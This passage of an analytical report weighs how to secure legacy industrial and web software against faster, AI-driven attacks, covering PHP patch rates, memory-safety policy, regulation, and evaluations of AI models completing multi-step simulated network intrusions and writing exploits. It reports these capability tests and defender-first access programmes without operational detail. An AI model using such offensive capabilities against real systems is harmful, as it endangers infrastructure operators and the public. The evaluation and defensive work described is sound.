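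The counts are rough. More than half of PHP services hide their version, and some Linux distributions fix the flaw without changing the version number, so Censys lists some safe servers as vulnerable. A separate survey first found 46,182 vulnerable websites in Austria. On rechecking, 28,622 were still vulnerable and 6,322 had updated, according to Heute's *Tausende Websites in Österreich mit großen PHP-Lücken* (2026). The surveyors couldn't recheck the other 11,238, nearly twice as many as had visibly updated. The patch rate among the sites they could recheck was 18 percent in Austria, about 6 percent in Germany, and 38 to 40 percent in Lithuania, Cyprus and Malta.

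Most operators who waited to install the fix seem to have avoided a break-in. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins after about three weeks. The attack depends on how each server is set up, so one exploit is hard to use everywhere. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reports that the security firm Kaspersky found attackers had selected only 240 of about 19,000 devices they discovered. The small number of break-ins may make operators less willing to hurry next time.

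PHP is close to the best case for patching speed. The update was free, a web server restarts in seconds, and security agencies on several continents were urging people to act. Even so, operators had updated less than a quarter of the visible vulnerable services after five days. PHP's developers then issued another update on October 26, for the Brotli flaw, and announced more critical fixes for November 19, so a plant that stops only once a year would have missed all three rounds.

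### The operator's case for waiting

Operators have good reasons to distrust updates. In March 2008 an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system. The missing data triggered the plant's safety systems as if the cooling water level had fallen, and a reactor shut down for two days.

Operators without a test laboratory have to find such problems on the live plant. Memory-safe replacements can also cause new shutdowns. An old C program may read slightly past the end of a buffer every day with no visible effect, while its Rust replacement would stop. Stopping is safer on a web server, but in a pumping station it may be the accident that the operator most wants to avoid, so engineers have to design what the controller does after an error before they install the new code.

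Michael Daniel, who was White House cybersecurity coordinator under Barack Obama, thinks faster attacks are changing how businesses weigh testing patches against installing them quickly. In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), he says most businesses had almost no tolerance for breaking things, so they tested patches exhaustively. They had time, because a demonstration of an attack took a month or two to appear and another month or two to reach the kits that criminals use. He says this now takes hours or days. He compares a 1 percent risk that a patch breaks something with an attack that could cost $50 million.

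His example can be made more exact. Let q be the chance that an untested patch stops the plant and B the cost of the stoppage. Let r be the chance of an attack during the testing period and A its cost. If testing would catch any fault, it is worth the wait when

rA < qB.

Suppose a stoppage costs $5 million. Using Daniel's figures of a 1 percent chance that an untested update causes a stoppage and a $50 million loss from a breach, installing without testing has an expected cost of $50,000. Testing first is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a breach during the delay is below 0.1 percent. Under the old timetable, that chance was close to zero for the first month. Daniel says attackers exploit 5 or 6 percent of flaws. If the figure is 5 percent and attackers reach one in ten exposed operators within a month, the chance of a breach is 0.5 percent. Waiting then has an expected cost of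 $250,000, so the operator should install at once.

Small changes reverse this answer. If the stoppage costs $50 million, qB is $500,000 and the operator should test first. CISA adds only about 200 flaws a year to its catalog of those known to be exploited, out of more than 40,000 published. At that rate r would be 0.05 percent, waiting would cost $25,000, and testing first would be better even with the cheaper stoppage. An operator does best to patch quickly when attacks on a flaw have begun and the device faces the internet, and to test first when the controller is well isolated.

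A verified replacement improves the tradeoff if it reduces later patching, since each patch carries its own risk q. But the first installation is a bigger change than any patch, and an operator whose controller is working has no ongoing attack to justify the risk.

### Protection without replacement

Forescout's chief executive, Barry Mainz, says operators of equipment they can't easily patch should prioritize containing the risk over patching. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours*, the company advises isolating devices that can't be patched and switching off unneeded services, such as FTP, Telnet and web administration pages. Operators can often do this between outages. Forescout also wants buyers to require suppliers to state how long they will support a product.

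Closing off administration pages would have prevented many of the confirmed PHP break-ins, which mainly involved Palo Alto Networks firewalls with those pages open to the internet. An operator who puts a protective device like these firewalls in front of old equipment also gives attackers a new target.

Filters that block known attacks offer limited protection. Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, updated its rules as the PHP attacks appeared, but its chief technology officer told customers that this was only a stopgap. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* explains that the attack has no fixed text for a filter to look for, because it works by making a request fail at the wrong moment. PHP's developers warned that such measures don't make a server safe, according to Gulf News' *Websites across Europe taken down as PHP flaws spark alarm* (2026).

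A proxy placed between the network and an old device protects the device better if it checks the complete format of every incoming message and forwards only those that fit the protocol exactly. Malformed messages then never reach the device's flawed parser. If the proxy's own parser is memory-safe or formally verified, a malformed message also can't take over the proxy through a memory error. Microsoft's verified parsers do a similar job for Azure's virtual networks.

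For old industrial machines, the serial-to-IP converter is a good place for such a proxy because their network traffic already passes through it. Forescout estimates that more than ten million converters are in service, and it recently found 22 new flaws in three model lines. A utility could replace a converter with a verified one during a short interruption and leave the 30-year-old machine alone. This would be far cheaper than replacing the machine, but someone would still have to visit every site.

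A proxy of this kind blocks malformed messages but allows harmful ones that follow the rules. Many old industrial protocols don't check who is sending a command, so an intruder on the network could still send a valid order to stop the pumps. The operator would need to add limits, similar to those in Omohundro's gatekeeper, on which commands the proxy accepts and from whom. Where a control room only needs readings, a data diode (hardware that passes data in one direction) blocks commands entirely.

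RAND, in *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), proposes four-to-six-week cycles in which experts meet and produce concrete guidance on assessing software with AI. Operators could apply new guidance that often to settings and filters, but not to equipment they can shut down at most once a year.

Even easy security steps don't happen automatically. Telnet, an old protocol for remote login, sends passwords unencrypted, and switching it off is easy where nobody depends on it. Yet Forescout found in its latest comparison that Telnet use in manufacturing had risen from 5 to 12 percent. Hackers recently targeted controllers at US water utilities and energy companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

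## What deadlines, rules and disasters have done to the delay

Vendors and operators who gain little from replacing working software might still do it if a government orders them to, a buyer insists on it, or a failure does them enough damage. The US government has so far asked for memory safety but not required it. Other cases show what stronger pressure has achieved, though none of them involved old industrial equipment.

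### What the agencies asked vendors to do

CISA first raised the idea in a blog post. It suggested that companies publish a "memory safety roadmap" and warned the industry not to "kick the can down the road another decade through inaction". In December 2023 the request became more detailed. In CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), eight agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK urged senior executives at every software manufacturer to publish a plan for eliminating memory errors from their products. They wanted the chief executive or another business executive to sign it. The plan should include:

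1. phases with dates and outcomes
2. a date after which the company will write new code only in memory-safe languages
3. training for developers
4. a way to deal with the C and C++ libraries that the product depends on
5. regular progress updates, perhaps every three or six months
6. a commitment to label every published flaw with the type of coding error behind it.

All six parts concern the vendor's own code and records, and none covers how the safer product gets to customers. A vendor could follow its roadmap exactly while its customers kept running the old product. The agencies also acknowledged that memory-safe languages are less available for operational technology, where a vendor would first have to demonstrate performance, reliability and real-time behavior. For programs that a team can't convert, they suggested a memory-safe wrapper that checks every input, much like a proxy in front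 of an old controller.

In October 2024, CISA and the FBI set a non-binding deadline in *Product Security Bad Practices*, which was written mainly for companies whose software supports critical infrastructure. The guidance called it dangerous to start a new product line in a memory-unsafe language when a safe one was readily available, and equally dangerous to have no published memory-safety roadmap for an existing product by January 1, 2026. The roadmap was supposed to prioritize exposed or sensitive code, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption, and the vendor was supposed to make "a reasonable effort" to follow it.

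TechRepublic's headline, *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, therefore overstates the request. A vendor could meet the deadline for an existing product by publishing a credible plan, and could keep maintaining its C++ code.

The agencies exempted products whose vendors had announced that support would end before 2030. This spares vendors from planning work on products they are about to drop, but industrial equipment often stays in service long after support ends, so the exemption covers many of the devices least likely to get a fix any other way.

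After receiving 78 public comments, CISA and the FBI issued a second version of *Product Security Bad Practices* in January 2025. The guidance remained voluntary, and it explicitly covers software that runs on operational technology. The date moved from the description of the bad practice to the recommended actions, which ask for a roadmap "by the end of 2025". The agencies also added a note that vendors could rely on hardware or compiler protections in the short term and rewrite high-risk components over time.

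In June 2025 the NSA and CISA published another guide. The agencies urged organizations to consider whether memory-safe languages were practical for them, and explained how to make other code safer where they weren't (NSA, 2025). The announcement didn't repeat the January 2026 date. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* quotes a passage about recognizing where unsafe languages "remain practical necessities". This is sensible engineering advice, but it also gives reluctant vendors a reason to do nothing.

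### What came of the January 2026 deadline

There is no official tally of the vendors that published roadmaps. As of May 2026, CISA had issued no scorecard.

Most public plans come from companies that had already started, such as Google and Microsoft. Both are adding memory-safe code, but neither has promised a date for removing all of its C and C++. Cloudflare, Fortinet and BeyondTrust mention memory-safety roadmaps in their progress reports on CISA's Secure by Design pledge, a separate voluntary scheme that began in May 2024. None of the five companies is known for making pump controllers or protective relays.

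Hundreds of companies have signed the pledge, but it is a weak test of memory safety. One of its goals is to reduce at least one whole class of flaws, and each company picks the class, so a signatory could work on database flaws without addressing its memory errors.

Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes discouraging findings from CISA's review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. In the agency's catalog of exploited flaws, 41.5 percent of entries belong to types that have been on a list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common types would have counted as "unforgivable" under a standard published in 2007. According to the article, CISA doesn't explain why years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered.

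The review can't show whether the roadmaps worked. Fiscal year 2025 ended in September, three months before the deadline, and attackers that year mostly exploited code written much earlier. A fair test would compare vendors that published roadmaps with similar vendors that didn't, over several years, but nobody has collected the data.

A request to executives also addresses only some of the obstacles inside a company. Consumer Reports' *Memory Safety Convening Report* lists programmers who dislike the new languages, managers who distrust them, and the need for new tools on every platform a company supports. A signed roadmap might overcome the managers' distrust, but it doesn't pay for the tools.

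Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who ran the Secure by Design work at CISA and helped persuade companies to take the pledge, have since left the agency. In November 2026 they started a software safety organization to extend that work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

### Four precedents

| Precedent | Source of pressure | Result |
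|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, class A1 (1985) | The top grade in a US defense standard | A handful of products |
| Pentium division error (1994) | A $475 million loss for Intel | Proofs about a rival's chip within a year; the main method for part of Intel's chips by 2008 |
| Quantum-resistant encryption (standards in 2024) | A public threat, with proposed end dates in 2030 and 2035 | Over half of one large network's web traffic from people by October 2025 |
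| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | A law with fines | Reporting duties since September 2026; main duties due in December 2027 |

### The Orange Book's verified class

In 1985 the US Department of Defense issued the final version of its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book because of its cover. Government evaluators graded systems from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. An A1 system needed no more security features than a B3 system, but its maker had to supply much stronger evidence. The maker wrote a mathematical model of the security policy, such as a rule that users without clearance can't read secret files, then wrote a formal specification of the design and proved that it obeyed the model. The maker needed only an informal argument and tests to show that the code matched the design, so an A1 rating guaranteed less than seL4's proofs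 do.

Only a handful of products earned an A1 rating, including Honeywell's SCOMP and a security kernel from Gemini Computers. Digital Equipment Corporation built a kernel for its VAX computers to meet A1 and tested it with customers, but cancelled it in 1990. Steve Lipner, who managed the project, later blamed weak demand. Export controls would also have kept the kernel from many foreign buyers.

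The lower grades did much better. A 1987 federal policy, known as "C2 by '92", gave agencies five years to reach C2 on systems with several users, and many vendors obtained C2 ratings, including Microsoft for Windows NT. C2 and A1 came from the same standard and evaluators, so buyers' demand probably explains part of the difference. A defense agency could avoid the expense of A1 by giving every user of a machine the highest clearance or by keeping secret data on a separate network.

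However, C2 was also far cheaper to meet than A1, since it mostly required logins, file permissions and audit records that a commercial system needed anyway. We therefore can't tell how much A1 was held back by a lack of buyers and how much by the price of the proofs. We also don't know what a firm requirement to buy A1 systems would have achieved, because the government never imposed one widely. Even if AI makes the proofs cheap, a vendor would still want to know that somebody will buy the product.

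### Intel's division error

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. The chip worked out each digit of a quotient by looking it up in a table, and five of the table's 1,066 entries were missing. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374.

Intel estimated that the error would affect one in nine billion random divisions. At first it replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate arithmetic. IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, and in December Intel offered a replacement to anyone who asked. It set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

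Chipmakers began proving parts of their designs correct afterwards, though no law required it. In 1995 AMD, Intel's competitor, had specialists use a computer to check a proof of the division algorithm in its next processor. Intel's engineers verified the arithmetic circuits of later Pentium chips. By the Core i7 of 2008, they relied mainly on formal verification to check the part of the processor that carries out instructions, and it replaced much of the usual simulation.

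The earlier test, pL > c, explains why this disaster worked so well. The loss L fell on the company that could prevent the next error. A $5 million verification program that guards against a $475 million loss pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that loss by just over 1 percentage point. A software vendor's own L is usually much smaller because most software licenses disclaim liability. Software vendors can also patch errors after release, while a chipmaker can't rewire a circuit with a patch.

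Intel's error may only have hastened a change that was already coming. Researchers had greatly improved automatic methods for checking circuits in the years before 1994. AMD adopted proof without suffering a loss of its own, and might have done so even without Intel's example.

Only a small fraction of Pentium owners asked for the free replacement, so the disaster improved later chips more than those already in use. The proofs covered only the properties engineers had thought to specify. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets from processors by measuring how long operations take, which a proof that a chip divides correctly does not rule out.

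### Quantum-resistant encryption

In 2016 the US standards agency NIST asked for replacements for the encryption a quantum computer could break, and in August 2024 it published the first three standards. In a draft that November, it proposed discouraging the weaker forms of the old encryption after 2030 and disallowing all quantum-vulnerable encryption after 2035. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by October 2026 NIST was setting out migration deadlines and steps for organizations to take.

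These dates directly affect federal agencies and their suppliers. The NSA has set separate dates for national security systems. New equipment for those systems is to support the new algorithms from January 2027. In 2024 the White House estimated that the federal migration, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035.

Part of the web has moved much faster than the dates require. In October 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used quantum-resistant key agreement. That was 14 months after the standards came out and about ten years before the proposed cutoff. Browser makers had turned the new method on by default through automatic updates, and Cloudflare had turned it on for the websites it serves. A few organizations controlled both ends of the connection and users didn't have to do anything, so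 the federal deadline can't have been the main cause.

Cloudflare's figure measures traffic, not devices, so a busy phone counts for more than a substation that sends one reading an hour. It also covers only how two computers agree on a secret key. The switch to new digital signatures, which establish who is at the other end, is slower because the new signatures are much larger.

There is no evidence yet of how deadlines affect industrial equipment, because the proposed end dates are years away. But the dates do give manufacturers of controllers that last 20 years a reason to plan now. No agency has proposed a date after which C becomes unacceptable. CISA's guidance asked each vendor only for its own plan, and a vendor can leave its old code in C indefinitely without breaking any rule.

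A deadline for one change can also bring about another. When Microsoft, Apple and Amazon adopted the new algorithms, they shipped formally verified versions.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of the four that imposes legal duties on most makers of connected products. It took effect in December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, including products sold years ago. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) also addresses open-source maintainers, because manufacturers depend on their code.

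The law's main duties are due to apply from December 11, 2027. Products must then reach the market without known exploitable flaws, expose as little as possible to attackers, and get security updates, normally for at least five years. Cars, aircraft and medical devices fall under separate rules. The law requires neither memory-safe languages nor proofs, so a manufacturer can comply with well-maintained C code.

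It will affect old equipment slowly. The main duties apply to units sold from that date, and to older ones only if their makers substantially modify them. If controllers last 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 20 percent of those in service will fall under the main duties by the end of 2031. A five-year support period ends long before such a controller is replaced.

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. They change a vendor's calculation if regulators treat its old code as a breach. Let F be the fine and e the chance of having to pay it. The vendor now replaces the code when

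pL + eF > c.

Suppose a rewrite costs €10 million and would save the vendor €3 million in expected losses. If the fine is €15 million, the vendor goes ahead only if it thinks its chance of being fined without the rewrite is above 47 percent. For a vendor with sales of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €50 million and the threshold falls to 14 percent. The same law may therefore lead a large manufacturer to rewrite its software but not a small one.

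Nobody can measure the law's effect after two months of reporting duties, and that effect will be hard to isolate later. A separate EU directive extends product liability to software sold from December 2026, so vendors will soon face a greater risk of lawsuits as well as fines. AI tools are also finding many more flaws, so vendors would be shipping more fixes even without the law.

The European Commission proposed the law in September 2022, and its main duties will begin five years and three months later. If a government started drafting a similar law on the first day of a two-year head start and moved at the same speed, the main duties would begin more than three years after the head start ended. Rules therefore have to exist before a short head start begins if they are to help during it.

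### US policy in 2026

The US removed some duties while the EU was adding them. From 2022, federal agencies had to obtain signed statements from software producers confirming that the producers followed secure development practices. A June 2025 executive order removed requirements for supporting evidence and validation and dropped planned additions to federal purchasing rules, according to Chertoff Group's *The Latest Cybersecurity Executive Order*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order on Cybersecurity Rolling Back Some Prior Policies* adds that agencies must still weigh cybersecurity risk when they buy.

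On January 23, 2026, the White House budget office ended the government-wide requirement for signed statements. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains that each agency now sets its own policy for checking software and hardware. An agency may still ask for the statements or for a list of a product's components. It could also demand memory-safe code in its contracts, but vendors would then face different terms from different agencies, which would send a weaker signal than a single large buyer could.

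Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, concentrates on finding and patching flaws. The text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out several tasks, most of them due within 30 days:

- CISA was to issue binding directives to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems.
- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.
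- CISA was to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.
- Budget officials were to look for grant money for developers of AI that detects flaws.

The order contains nothing on memory-safe languages, formal verification or purchasing terms. CISA's binding directives apply to federal agencies, not to water companies or controller manufacturers. The clearinghouse could shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and the release of a patch, but an operator who stops the plant every 18 months would still wait until the next outage to install it.

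The order also creates a small head start. Developers of AI models with advanced cyber capabilities can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the models to other trusted partners, who get them before the public does. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. Thirty days is enough to search important code for flaws and perhaps fix some of them, but far too short to replace a component in a power station.

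CISA published a four-year strategy on October 26, 2026, that focuses mainly on operational technology, according to *CISAの新サイバー戦略が、ソフトウェア開発に求めるもの*, a post by GitLab, a software company with products to sell to agencies. CISA gave itself 60 days to review its existing services, 180 days to publish an action plan and a year to report on progress. Those deadlines apply to CISA, and utilities and vendors will learn what the strategy means for them, if anything, when the action plan comes out in 2027.

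### Paperwork and frozen technology

Opponents of mandates argue that companies respond by producing documents, and the signed statements are the best example. These forms described how a producer developed its software but were no evidence about the code itself, so a company could follow every listed practice and still ship a buffer overflow. When the budget office withdrew the requirement, it criticized "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". "Unproven" is fair, but the office had no proof that the forms failed either, and its replacement policy is just as untested.

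Mandates can also tie buyers to one technology. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense chose Ada, a language designed for reliable military software, as its standard, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Most commercial programmers adopted C and C++ instead, so Ada tools and staff became harder to find. Program managers obtained waivers, and the department dropped the mandate in 1997. Ada is now on the NSA's list of memory-safe languages, so the choice was technically good, but the department couldn't get its own suppliers to keep using it.

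Google (2025) proposes avoiding the second problem with a standard that defines the result, such as a program that never reads outside its buffers or uses memory after releasing it, and sets measurable levels of assurance. A vendor could reach a given level with Rust, with hardware that checks each memory access, or with a proof, so the rule wouldn't have to change if a better method than Rust appeared in 2030. CISA and the FBI already allow some of this flexibility in their guidance.

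This answers the objection about frozen technology better than the one about paperwork, because someone still has to check that a product reaches the level it claims. Orange Book evaluations could take years, and a vendor might be selling a newer version before the old one was graded. Machine-checked proofs could shorten that wait. A buyer with the code, the theorem and the proof can run the checker in minutes or hours, and a vendor can't pass the check by signing a form.

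However, the vendor could choose to prove a weak theorem, so a rule that accepts proofs has to specify what they must prove. NIST has in effect done this for encryption, since its ML-KEM standard defines what a correct implementation computes. Pump controllers differ from plant to plant, so an agency could not write one specification for all of them. It could write specifications for the parts that many controllers share, such as the code that reads messages in a common industrial protocol, and require proofs for those first.

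## How much time dangerous cyber capabilities leave

Laws and purchasing rules take years to change what software utilities run, so how much they help depends on when AI can attack at scale. In the spring of 2026, AI systems began to prove useful facts about real software and, within weeks, to carry out long attacks on simulated networks. AI companies have tried to make up for this short gap by giving selected defenders their strongest models first, and attackers also need time to catch up. Together, these delays probably last between a few months and two years.

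### An attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are puzzles in which a model must exploit a flaw to find hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could solve expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time.

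Intruders have to combine skills that puzzles test one at a time, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens (word fragments).

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. By May a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

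A little arithmetic shows why models went so quickly from never finishing to often finishing. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability

P = p³².

In an attack of about 32 steps, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes only 3 percent of its attempts. Completing 30 percent requires about 96.3 percent reliability per step, and completing 60 percent requires about 98.4 percent. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a small gain in reliability still makes a model much more likely to complete a long attack.

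AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, so it is closer to a power station or waterworks. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network and never really attempted the industrial part. A month later, the newer version completed the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

Neither network has anyone defending it, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can take over small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but doesn't claim to know how it would do against well-defended ones.

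### How quickly the estimates went out of date

AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

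The revision matters a lot over a two-year head start. The length grows 8-fold if it doubles every 8 months and 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

One of AISI's examples shows how far the newest models ran ahead of the earlier trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could handle tasks of about 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours takes a 30-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings, which at 4.7 months each would have taken until August 2027. But in the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model of its time.

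These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so it can't measure the newest models on longer tasks. It also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which leads it to underestimate what they can do. A separate Lyptus Research study, which tested ten security professionals, found a slightly slower pace. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019.

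OpenAI grades its models' hacking ability on its own scale, whose top level is Critical. Under the 2025 version, a model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra this rating, the first of its models to receive it. Seven months earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had become the first model OpenAI treated as High, the level below. OpenAI is judging its own product and has reasons to rate it too high or too low, because a high rating impresses security customers but also obliges the company to restrict the model.

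By November OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, the one behind the Linux kernel exploits. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) quotes an OpenAI post claiming that the model outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks.

### Proofs and attacks by date

The table sets these results beside what AI could do to rebuild or prove real software at the time.

| 2026 | Rebuilding and proving | Attacking |
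|---|---|---|
| By April | AI rebuilds zlib in Lean and proves that decompression reverses compression | Mythos Preview finishes the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | AI translates Bun's 535,000 lines into Rust and proves two theorems about one cryptographic function | A newer version finishes in 6 of 10 and completes the industrial network |
| July and August | Engineers and AI prove part of a Linux camera parser; the attempt on WireGuard has no published result | OpenAI's agents break into a real company during a test; researchers build a working attack on PHP |
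| September to November | Two cryptographic algorithms with AI-assisted proofs are in preview builds of Windows | OpenAI rates Astra Critical; its next model writes 948 Linux exploits |

AI tools became able to verify a small library with a clear specification at about the same time as they became able to attack one. But they could attack an old industrial controller before they could verify its software, because they still can't reliably translate low-level firmware or prove properties of the unsafe code it needs.

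We would expect this if both abilities come from the same general skill with code. Mythos Preview, for example, wrote the tests for Intel's C-to-Rust translator and took over AISI's network.

The comparison has a serious weakness. AISI measures attacks with the same tasks year after year, but nobody has an equivalent record for proofs about real software, so the left-hand column partly reflects which proofs people happened to try. Galois plans to build benchmarks that track the quality of AI proofs over time, and these might show that AI could have proved more in early 2026 than anyone asked it to.

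### Giving defenders the model first

A company that builds a dangerous model can give defenders a head start by limiting who uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company kept the model from the public because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models soon and wanted important software repaired before then.

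OpenAI's Daybreak program has two main tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders access to powerful models, and Daybreak Red gives a smaller group models for simulating attacks. The related Patch the Planet project pays for outside help with open-source software. OpenAI has also announced $1 billion for security staff who protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the company calls the current period the "Defender's Window".

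It is hard to keep attackers out of such programs without also shutting out defenders. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, a startup founder with a hobbyist's interest in security, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's license. He pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had once found a flaw and asked it to find others at least as serious. Within two hours it found one that could let an attacker take over servers running Ubuntu. Justicz reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it, but a criminal with a convincing license could have kept it secret. Justicz also complains that OpenAI has since weakened the Blue tier, so honest defenders may now have worse tools than attackers who use freely available models with the safeguards removed.

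Others may soon find a flaw that only defenders know about. The OpenSSH developers, whose software administrators use to log in to remote machines, have several times seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that AI had already identified, according to Hackaday. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, found 18 flaws that projects had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

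### How many flaws defenders fixed

Glasswing is a direct test of whether defenders can use a head start, because Anthropic publishes how many flaws it has reported to open-source projects and how many of those the projects have fixed. The May figures for flaws of every severity come from a copy posted by Openwall, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Date | Flaws counted | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
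|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2026 | High or critical severity | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| May 22, 2026 | All | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2, 2026 | All | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of unfixed flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Between the two dates, projects fixed about three flaws a day and received 21 new reports a day. At that rate of fixing, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

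Many of the reports were recent, and software developers conventionally get 90 days before a finder publishes a flaw. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, more than five months earlier, only 39 percent of those flaws would have been fixed.

Anthropic's numbers are imprecise. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that removing duplicates lowered the November total, so the totals for the two dates aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic may also miss some fixes that projects don't announce. But Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Much of the difference between his count and Anthropic's is probably flaws whose details Anthropic hasn't published yet.

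People are the bottleneck at every stage. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94 percent of those to be real, but that share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Others now get reports that nobody has checked. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 of the 34 he analyzed weren't vulnerabilities. In a European review of 27 projects, by contrast, software maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 issues they assessed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

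Defenders move much faster when they own the code. Companies used a public Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month, but Anthropic didn't publish how many they had fixed.

Extra engineers may help too. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in its first week, Patch the Planet proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 bug reports across 19 open-source projects. OpenAI hasn't published a running count like Anthropic's. According to The Vanguard USA, the news site CyberScoop reports that the owners have patched all the flaws OpenAI found with GPT-6 Cyber, including the 948 in Linux. Fernholz mentions only that OpenAI prepared patches for them. If CyberScoop is right, a company that sends finished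 repairs with its reports can get most of the flaws fixed, but outsiders can't easily check this.

Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the project releases the patch, so its count doesn't measure how many machines have installed it. Verified replacements need more review than patches, so maintainers would probably process them even more slowly.

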